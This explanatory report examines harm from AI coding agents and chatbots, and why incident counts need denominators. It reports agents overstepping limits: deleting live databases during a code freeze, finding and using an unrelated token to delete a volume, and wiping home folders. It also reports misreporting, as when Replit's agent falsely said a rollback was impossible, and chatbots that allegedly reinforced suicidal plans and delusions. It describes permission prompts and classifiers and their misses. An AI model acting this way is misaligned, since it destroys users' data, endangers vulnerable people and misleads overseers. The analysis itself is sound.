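# Harm from AI coding agents and chatbots in everyday use, and how often it happens

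## What counts as an incident, and why a count is not a rate

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, with or without a person's approval at each step. A chatbot is an AI model that people talk to, either as a general assistant such as ChatGPT or as a companion character. Both are now in everyday use, and there are reports of serious harm involving both.

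In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took about nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). But the founder has since said that the company recovered its data, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026).

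Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had harmful conversations with him for months and advised him on suicide (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, denies that the chatbot caused his death and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*).

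Nobody can tell from the two stories alone whether a developer who starts a coding agent tomorrow runs a risk of similar harm of one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. Estimating that risk requires knowing how these systems work, which events to count, and what to divide the count by.

### How a coding agent acts on a computer

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent adds a program that treats some of that text as commands and runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text it has already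 sent, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of commands.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The user has authorised a goal without specifying how to reach it, so the agent can take what researchers call an overeager action, a step towards finishing the task that goes beyond what the user authorised.

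How much damage such a step can do depends largely on credentials. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the command line, and on a developer's machine that often includes commands to remote services. Those services check a token, a string of characters that proves the sender has permission, and a valid token works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the request. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces the command behind the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab writes for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command is a short web request with a token in its header and an instruction to delete a storage volume.

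Software companies usually run more than one copy of a system. The production system is the live one that customers depend on. Developers try out changes on a staging copy, where a mistake does little harm. A command that is harmless in staging can do serious damage in production, and the staging and production versions of the command may differ only in an identifier. The request that Abdelwahab reproduces, for example, identifies its target by a string of letters and digits. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the PocketOS outage partly to the human decision to give the agent access to production at all.

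Backups reduce the loss but don't always prevent it. Railway's customers can schedule daily backups, which the company keeps for 6 days, weekly ones, which it keeps for 27 days, and monthly ones, according to Railway's *Backups*. A customer with only daily backups can lose up to a day of records, and one who notices the damage after a week has no clean daily copy left. An accident can also destroy the backups themselves. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the agent deleted PocketOS's backups along with the database. Coding agents have their own undo function, but it is limited. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the file, but it cannot undo changes to databases or other remote systems.

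That leaves the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the agent's next command before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. A session is one continuous stretch of work between a user and an AI system. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though, since most commands are routine. Anthropic published these figures to explain why, since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team subscriptions start in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated check called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky, and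 blocks the risky ones without asking the user first.

### What a chatbot retains, and what its safeguards do

Chatbots run on the same kind of model, which does not learn during a conversation. The program resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so a reply in the third hour can depend on something the user wrote in the first. The most text a model can handle in one call is called its context window. When a Codex conversation nears this limit, Bolin explains, the program replaces the history with a shorter version. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. A developer who types "leave the live database alone" in the morning therefore cannot rely on the model still receiving that instruction in the afternoon.

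Nothing carries over from one chat to another unless the company builds a feature for it. This matters for safety because, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains, a request can look ordinary on its own but alarming beside something the user wrote in an earlier chat. OpenAI addresses this with what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separately from the long-term memory that personalises replies.

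OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and point the user to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers check the replies and block those that break the rules. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests a break. When a user appears to be planning to harm someone else, human reviewers read the conversation and may refer it to the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. It has since added a feature that can notify another person that the user may need support, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*.

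All of this is OpenAI's own account of what it intends. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI also concedes that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gives the example of a chatbot that correctly offers a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its training should have prevented. Tests that use only single messages will miss failures of this kind.

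### Failures, incidents, hazards and near misses

A failure is a system doing something that its user or maker did not want, whether or not anyone comes to harm. An incident requires harm. The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew up the wording. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

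- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Health includes mental health, and property includes an organisation's finances, so a psychological crisis and a lost database both qualify. A death makes an incident "serious". The full definition is broader than harm from everyday use because it also covers harm from development, such as copyright infringement in training a model.

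An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The two definitions differ only in whether the harm is actual or potential, a distinction that the OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats as the starting point for the whole scheme. A hazard need not involve a malfunction, so an agent that holds production credentials and runs with its approval prompts switched off is arguably a hazard before it has done anything wrong.

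Near misses, failures that somebody caught or that happened to do no damage, count as hazards under the OECD scheme. The public knows about three from Anthropic's own offices only because the company chose to publish them. The auto mode classifier stopped all three. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, the request was for read-only access to billing, but the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

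The definitions are easy to apply in some cases and contentious in others. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the PocketOS deletion as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential" (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*). It also lists an earlier deletion by the coding tool Replit as an incident (OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*). In the Raine case, nobody disputes the death, but it is an AI incident only if the use of ChatGPT led to it "directly or indirectly", which is close to what the two sides are disputing in court. The definition does not specify how large a contribution has to be.

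A count of incidents does not measure how often agents fail, because an incident can occur even when the agent does what its user asked. If an engineer tells an agent to delete the wrong database and it obeys, the OECD would count an incident, since it includes harm from the use of AI. An agent can also fail without harming anyone, for example by wiping a scratch folder against instructions.

### Dividing by a measure of use

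Suppose users report 100 deletions of production data by coding agents in a year. The rate depends on how many sessions those agents ran. It is one reported deletion per 1,000 sessions if they ran 100,000, and one per million if they ran 100 million. A developer who starts 500 sessions a year, with the same independent risk in each, would have a 39% chance of at least one deletion that year at the first rate and about a 1 in 2,000 chance at the second.

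A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of use, such as sessions, messages or users. Without that denominator, even a trend is hard to interpret. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If reports of deletions had also doubled over those weeks, the rate of reports per user would not have changed.

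The same count can give very different rates, depending on which of several denominators is used. The table uses the hypothetical 100 deletions in 100,000 sessions and adds hypothetical figures for the other denominators.

| Denominator | Amount of use | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | What share of people lose data in the year, if nobody loses it twice? |
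| Sessions | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | How risky is it to start one piece of work? |
| Messages | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | How risky is one instruction to the agent? |
| Commands | 5 million | 1 in 50,000 | How often does a single step go wrong in this way? |
| Risky opportunities (commands that could destroy production data) | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | When the agent is in a position to do damage, how often does it? |

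A company reassuring customers and a critic can both be accurate, even if the company quotes the fourth row and the critic quotes the last. The last row comes closest to describing the agent's own behaviour. The others also depend on exposure, so an agent that only works on staging systems will have an excellent record per session however reckless it is. Insurers and employers want to know about exposure too, so the rate per user or per session is more useful to them.

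For chatbot harm that builds up over months, the natural unit is the user over a stated period, because the harm need not appear in any single message or session. The chatbot equivalent of a risky opportunity is a conversation in which the user shows signs of distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%, but that figure alone does not give the rate before or after the change.

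In practice, the choice of denominator often depends on what data are available. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to group requests into sessions when customers build their own agents on its models. For that traffic, it instead sampled 998,481 single actions and had Claude classify them. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Dividing the number of irreversible mistakes in that sample by the number of irreversible actions would therefore give a rate 125 times higher than dividing it by the number of all actions. The choice between users and sessions makes a smaller difference, but it still matters. Another Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 sessions for each person in the sample.

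Readers can also misinterpret a published percentage if they assume the wrong denominator. Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. If the pipeline flagged one in a thousand manually approved sessions (an invented figure), the harmful sessions it caught would be about 6 in 100,000 of all manually approved sessions, and the full rate would also include any it missed.

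The evidence below starts with case reports, first on coding agents and then on chatbots, because they show in most detail how harm comes about. Public databases collect such cases, and some laws require companies to report their own. Complaints that users post in public also cover failures that did little damage. None of these sources includes a denominator. Logs of coding sessions and population data on chatbot users can supply one, and in controlled tests researchers set it by deciding how many tasks to give each system. The report then combines the counts with the denominators, allowing for unreported failures, to see which rates the evidence supports.

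## Coding agents that deleted data or broke systems

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs applications from descriptions in ordinary English. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Lemkin's social media posts at the time and the replies of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

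Before the deletion, Lemkin struggled to stop the agent from inventing records in place of real ones, according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. The agent then wiped the live database during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

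The agent also misled Lemkin about whether he could get the data back, telling him that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes, and Masad said that users could restore a whole project with one click.

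Masad wrote that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and he called this "unacceptable". Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but cannot change anything. The need for such a mode suggests that Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model and that the software did not enforce it.

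The case is good evidence that an agent deleted live data against Lemkin's wishes, but weaker evidence of how clearly he had expressed them. He never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze or whether a later message seemed to lift it. The Stack also doubted that "production" was the right word for a project he had put together quickly to test the tool.

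### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS deletion did more harm because car rental companies needed the database to serve their customers. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day, 25 April 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On the Friday afternoon, Cursor's agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the hosting company Railway keeps a customer's data. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

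Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he didn't know it could also delete production data, and that nothing on Railway's token page warned him. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give the service commands. The API immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database, and its backups without asking for confirmation. The newest copy Crane could find at the time was three months old.

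The next day was a Saturday, and people were arriving at rental counters to pick up cars that the rental companies no longer had a record of. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still in the billing system but no longer had an account in the restored database.

### How much data PocketOS lost

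Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views within days, said that three months of reservations were gone. He wrote it before he knew that the data would be recovered. On the Sunday he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and he later said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of hearing about the problem. Leib reports that Cooper gave ABC News the same figure. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full".

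PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Railway recovered "a more recent backup" than the three-month-old one. Bookings made after that backup, such as those from the last hours before the deletion, could still be missing, and none of these accounts gives the backup's age. But Crane had already contacted lawyers and had good reason to complain about missing records, and the reports of the recovery mention no such complaint. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor gives "significant data loss", which matches Crane's first post but not his later statements.

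The widely quoted figure of 30 hours is also easy to misread, because it is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records. The missing data came back the following day.

### Two and a half years of course records

Alexey Grigorev described a similar accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That evening, the agent destroyed the live system behind DataTalks.Club, a separate project that runs online courses, including a database with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

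The accident involved Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file", and its destroy command removes everything on that list. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the new machine without that file, Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to build a second copy.

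Grigorev noticed and stopped it. He asked the agent to remove only the duplicates, and copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare it with the new one. When the agent unpacked the folder, the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new state file, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed running the destroy command instead of deleting the duplicates one at a time. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview about the accident, he recalls thinking that this made sense. The command removed the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic snapshots.

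AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that the loss would otherwise have been permanent for older courses. The lasting cost was a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Before the work began, the agent had recommended keeping the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. Grigorev rejected this safer setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

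### Home folders

In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command it ran listed three project folders followed by `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home folder. Willison (2025) reproduces the explanation Claude gave when the user showed it the log.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who works there (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux found that the model had tried to temporarily change `HOME`, the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, to point to a scratch folder, but had deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files a program can reach) and no automatic review of its actions.

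### The outage at Amazon Web Services

The Amazon case is harder to establish because the company disputes the main report of it. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS service went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises the report. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, and one source said the engineers had let it work "without intervention".

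Amazon replied in a blog post quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. It called the interruption "brief" and "extremely limited", and blamed "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It has since required peer review for production access.

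Both sides agree that the interruption happened and that an AI tool was involved, though Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence. They disagree about the cause and about whether there was a second outage, and public documents settle neither point.

A similar argument broke out in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. But Nolan (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

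### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

The agents in these cases went wrong in different ways. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by its own agent into four classes. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack the agent. Another is a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic wrote it did not currently see in practice. The other two classes fit the cases here.

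An agent is overeager when it goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's examples are using a credential that the agent happened to find and deleting something that seemed to be in the way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach, for instance by treating a shared resource as if it existed only for testing.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents among its own staff. In one, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens it could use, without asking. In another, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name running on a shared cluster, although it could have belonged to somebody else. The log also includes an attempt to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production database.

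The first of these closely resembles the PocketOS incident, up to the point where the PocketOS agent used the token it had found. Searching for the token and deleting a volume that nobody had mentioned were overeager by Anthropic's definition. The agent may also have made an honest mistake, if it treated the volume as part of staging. Better information about the volume might have prevented the loss of live data, but the agent would still have deleted things without permission.

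Grigorev's case is mostly an honest mistake. He wanted to remove the duplicates and went along with the destroy command, but neither he nor the agent considered that the state file now listed the live system. The deletions of home folders are also honest mistakes, and Sottiaux used that phrase for OpenAI's. The Replit deletion looks overeager, because the user had ruled out any changes.

Whether an agent's action is overeager depends on what the user authorised, which is often unclear. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions and tested whether the auto mode classifier would block them. It let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code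 changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, though the user has not clearly agreed to that.

### Credentials, confirmation and backups

Data loss required several conditions, and the agent's choice was only one of them. The table lists these conditions for the four cases with enough detail.

| Case | What the agent did | What gave it the power | Confirmation step | Backups | Outcome |
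|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changed the live database during a freeze | An agent in development could reach production data | The freeze was apparently only an instruction | Rollback worked, contrary to the agent's message | User recovered the data |
| PocketOS | Found a token and deleted a volume | The token covered the whole account | None in the API | Deleted or hidden along with the volume, but Railway had others offsite | Data restored, apparently in full |
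| DataTalks.Club | Ran the destroy command with the wrong state file | Full control of production through Terraform | User agreed without checking the plan | Snapshots vanished with the database, but AWS still had one | Data restored after 24 hours |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Deleted and recreated an environment, by the Financial Times' account | Misconfigured access controls, according to Amazon | No mandatory peer review | No loss of data reported | Service interrupted for 13 hours, by the same account |

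Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits and that every one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, or to one environment within it, and that this token had the widest access available. But he concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option produced a token with more access than the job needed. With a token limited to staging, the agent could presumably have deleted only staging data.

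Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. When Crane raised the alarm, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But a Railway employee had already described the same behaviour in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum. A customer there reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and losing production data. No involvement of an agent was reported. The employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

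Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy which disappears with the original is not a backup. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, while Railway kept separate disaster copies offsite. Crane could not restore the recent data himself, and for two days he did not know whether anyone could. Grigorev was in the same position until AWS found his snapshot. Both got their data back because their hosting companies had copies that the customers, and therefore their agents, could not reach.

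Most of the fixes afterwards changed the systems around the agent. Replit separated the databases, Railway delayed deletions and Amazon required a second engineer to approve access. Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The agent now drafts a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. Crane argues that written rules for an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", so the limits have to be built into the systems that the agent calls. In his own case, the agent deleted the volume despite the explicit safety rules he had put in the project's configuration.

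### AI failure or operator error

Many software engineers see the PocketOS story as a case of familiar human carelessness. The blogger idiallo asks why anyone would have an API that can delete an entire production database, and argues that if the agent had not called it, somebody else eventually would have. The blogger recalls editing the wrong command during a manual release in 2010 and deleting the main copy of a company's code. A colleague restored it, and the company then automated the process so that nobody could repeat the error. On this view, people who run important systems should expect mistakes from any source, and a company that leaves a powerful token unsecured is responsible for what happens next.

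Amazon made much the same argument about its outage. According to GeekWire, it blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Grigorev accepted blame unprompted. "This incident was my fault", he wrote, because he had let the agent run commands that he should have reviewed himself.

Crane accepts some of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer", he told a critic. But he says the companies he paid had advertised protections that weren't there, and he compares himself to a driver who has paid for airbags and finds out in a crash that the car has none. A commenter on idiallo's post similarly argued that a small company cannot redesign its host's API, and blamed firms that promote agents for sensitive work despite weak safeguards. In response to Amazon, Gizmodo conceded that a person could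 have made the same error but pointed out that in this case an agent did.

Most of these accounts come from people or companies with a stake in who or what gets blamed. Amazon sells both the cloud service and the coding agent, so a misconfigured role is the least damaging explanation for it. Railway has an interest in calling the agent reckless, and Crane had an interest in blaming his suppliers. Grigorev's account deserves more weight on this point because he had little to gain by criticising himself.

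Much of the argument is about who was to blame, which is separate from whether the agent failed. The agent at PocketOS did something its user did not want, and that is a failure however carelessly Crane had stored the token. Even Abdelwahab, whose company could have blamed the customer's token for everything, writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The DataTalks.Club case is less clear-cut, because Grigorev saw the proposed command and let it run. But the command was so destructive because the agent had swapped the state files, which Grigorev had not agreed to.

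Amazon is right that a person could have done the same, and the thread on Railway's forum supports this. But employers deciding whether to use agents also need to know whether an agent causes damage more or less often than an engineer with the same access, and neither side has offered a figure.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted a rule against guessing, written in capitals with an expletive, and continued, "and that's exactly what I did". It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this reply "the agent on the record, in writing". Replit's agent had given a similar reply the year before, writing of "a catastrophic failure on my part" and saying it had panicked after some database queries came back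 empty.

A model produces these replies in the same way as any other text, even though they read like testimony. The model received Crane's angry question along with its rules, the commands and their results, and wrote a plausible continuation. An apology that lists the broken rules would be very plausible whatever had led to the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also cites earlier studies in which AI agents acted sycophantically to appease the user. A model that tends to agree with its user will also tend to accept the user's accusations.

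Parts of a confession can still be useful because people can check them. The rules that Crane's agent cited were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, and the deletion command was on record. The stray `~/` that Claude pointed to was visible in the Mac user's log. But nobody can confirm from a log that an agent "panicked". The PocketOS agent's claim that it had guessed the volume belonged to staging fits the fact that it was working in staging, but its reply is the only direct evidence of the guess. So the evidence that the PocketOS agent made an honest mistake is weaker than the evidence that it acted overeagerly, which the commands show.

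A more practical reason for caution is that agents' statements can be false. In the Replit case, the agent that wrote about panicking also wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known how unreliable such statements were, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database. Anthropic applied the same caution in auto mode. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so that the prose cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action.

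Crane's post includes the command and the model's confession, but no reasoning from just before the command ran. Text written before the deletion would be better evidence than a later confession, because no one had yet accused the model of anything.

### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The PocketOS case shows that an agent can delete data without being asked, even with explicit safety rules and a leading model. Case reports also give the order of events, which statistics don't include. At PocketOS, the token came from an unrelated file and the backups disappeared with the volume. Anyone setting up an agent can check their own systems for both risks.

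Reports like these cannot show how often such deletions happen. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then watched the agent run more commands, and he concludes that "the pattern is clear". His list shows that his case was not unique, but not how many people used Cursor without such problems. Similarly, Sottiaux found that most of the GPT-5.6 deletions involved full access, but if most people who let Codex work on its own choose full access, most of the accidents would happen there even if the setting made no difference. There are good reasons to think the setting does make a difference, but a handful of reports is not enough to measure how much.

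The cases that become public are also not typical. Lemkin and Grigorev already wrote for an audience, and Crane's story had a nine-second deletion and a written confession. Failures that someone catches in time rarely get attention. David Loker, a vice-president at the code review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but would have taken down his company's production database if released. Nobody released it, so there was no outage to report. Human mistakes also get less attention. The Railway customer who reported deleting the wrong volume in April lost production data on the same platform and in the same month as Crane, but the forum thread about it has one reply.

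## Chatbots in cases of suicide, delusion and violence

Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. In most of the cases below the user has died, and other people have had to piece together what happened from the conversations. Lawyers choose which messages to quote in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and its claims are allegations until a court tests them. The company's answer to the complaint is also written to support one side.

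### Sewell Setzer

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year, aged 14. He had exchanged sexualised messages with a Game of Thrones chatbot, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia argued that the company had been negligent and its product was defective.

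The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective.

In January 2026, before a jury had heard the claims, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed "in principle" to settle her case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Companies settle both weak and strong cases, so the agreement is little evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

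### Adam Raine

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, according to the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents. He died in April 2025.

His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him by giving him information about methods, treating his plans as reasonable and offering to help him write a note to his family. They also allege that it isolated him. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In late March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it where anyone would see it, and offered their conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you".

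OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same conversations, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company points to the more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to help. It also notes that he had described to the chatbot recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he first used it, Bloomberg Law reports.

The complaint supports parts of that answer. The parents' lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call "perfunctory", and that it responded to his most explicit messages by gently suggesting he reach out for help. They also quote him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which was before ChatGPT existed.

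Edelson PC writes that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. The parents' lawyers take this as proof that the company could see the crisis and let the conversations continue. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they add that OpenAI used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If the referrals OpenAI cites numbered about 100, there was roughly one for every four flagged messages, though nobody has shown that the referrals correspond to those messages.

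The lawyers also write that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That total may include many of the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence, because a message that gives the number of a suicide crisis line also mentions suicide.

OpenAI's referrals are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT ignored the danger, but they do little to answer the parents' main allegation, which concerns what the chatbot wrote between the referrals. If the quoted replies are genuine, they fell short of OpenAI's own published standards, because the company says it trains ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm. Their son's earlier suicidal thoughts don't change that, since safeguards exist for people with such a history, but they do make it harder to show that the failures led to his death.

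### Stein-Erik Soelberg and cases of delusion

Police said that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court over his suicide.

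Both estates allege that he spent hundreds of hours over several months with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and that it reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit over his suicide because a similar case was under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, writing that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must defer to a state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

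The ruling lets the case proceed but does not address whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. Seeborg treated the two deaths as separate questions. A company might know that its chatbot could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could make a user dangerous to others, or the reverse. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have warned about one risk and not the other.

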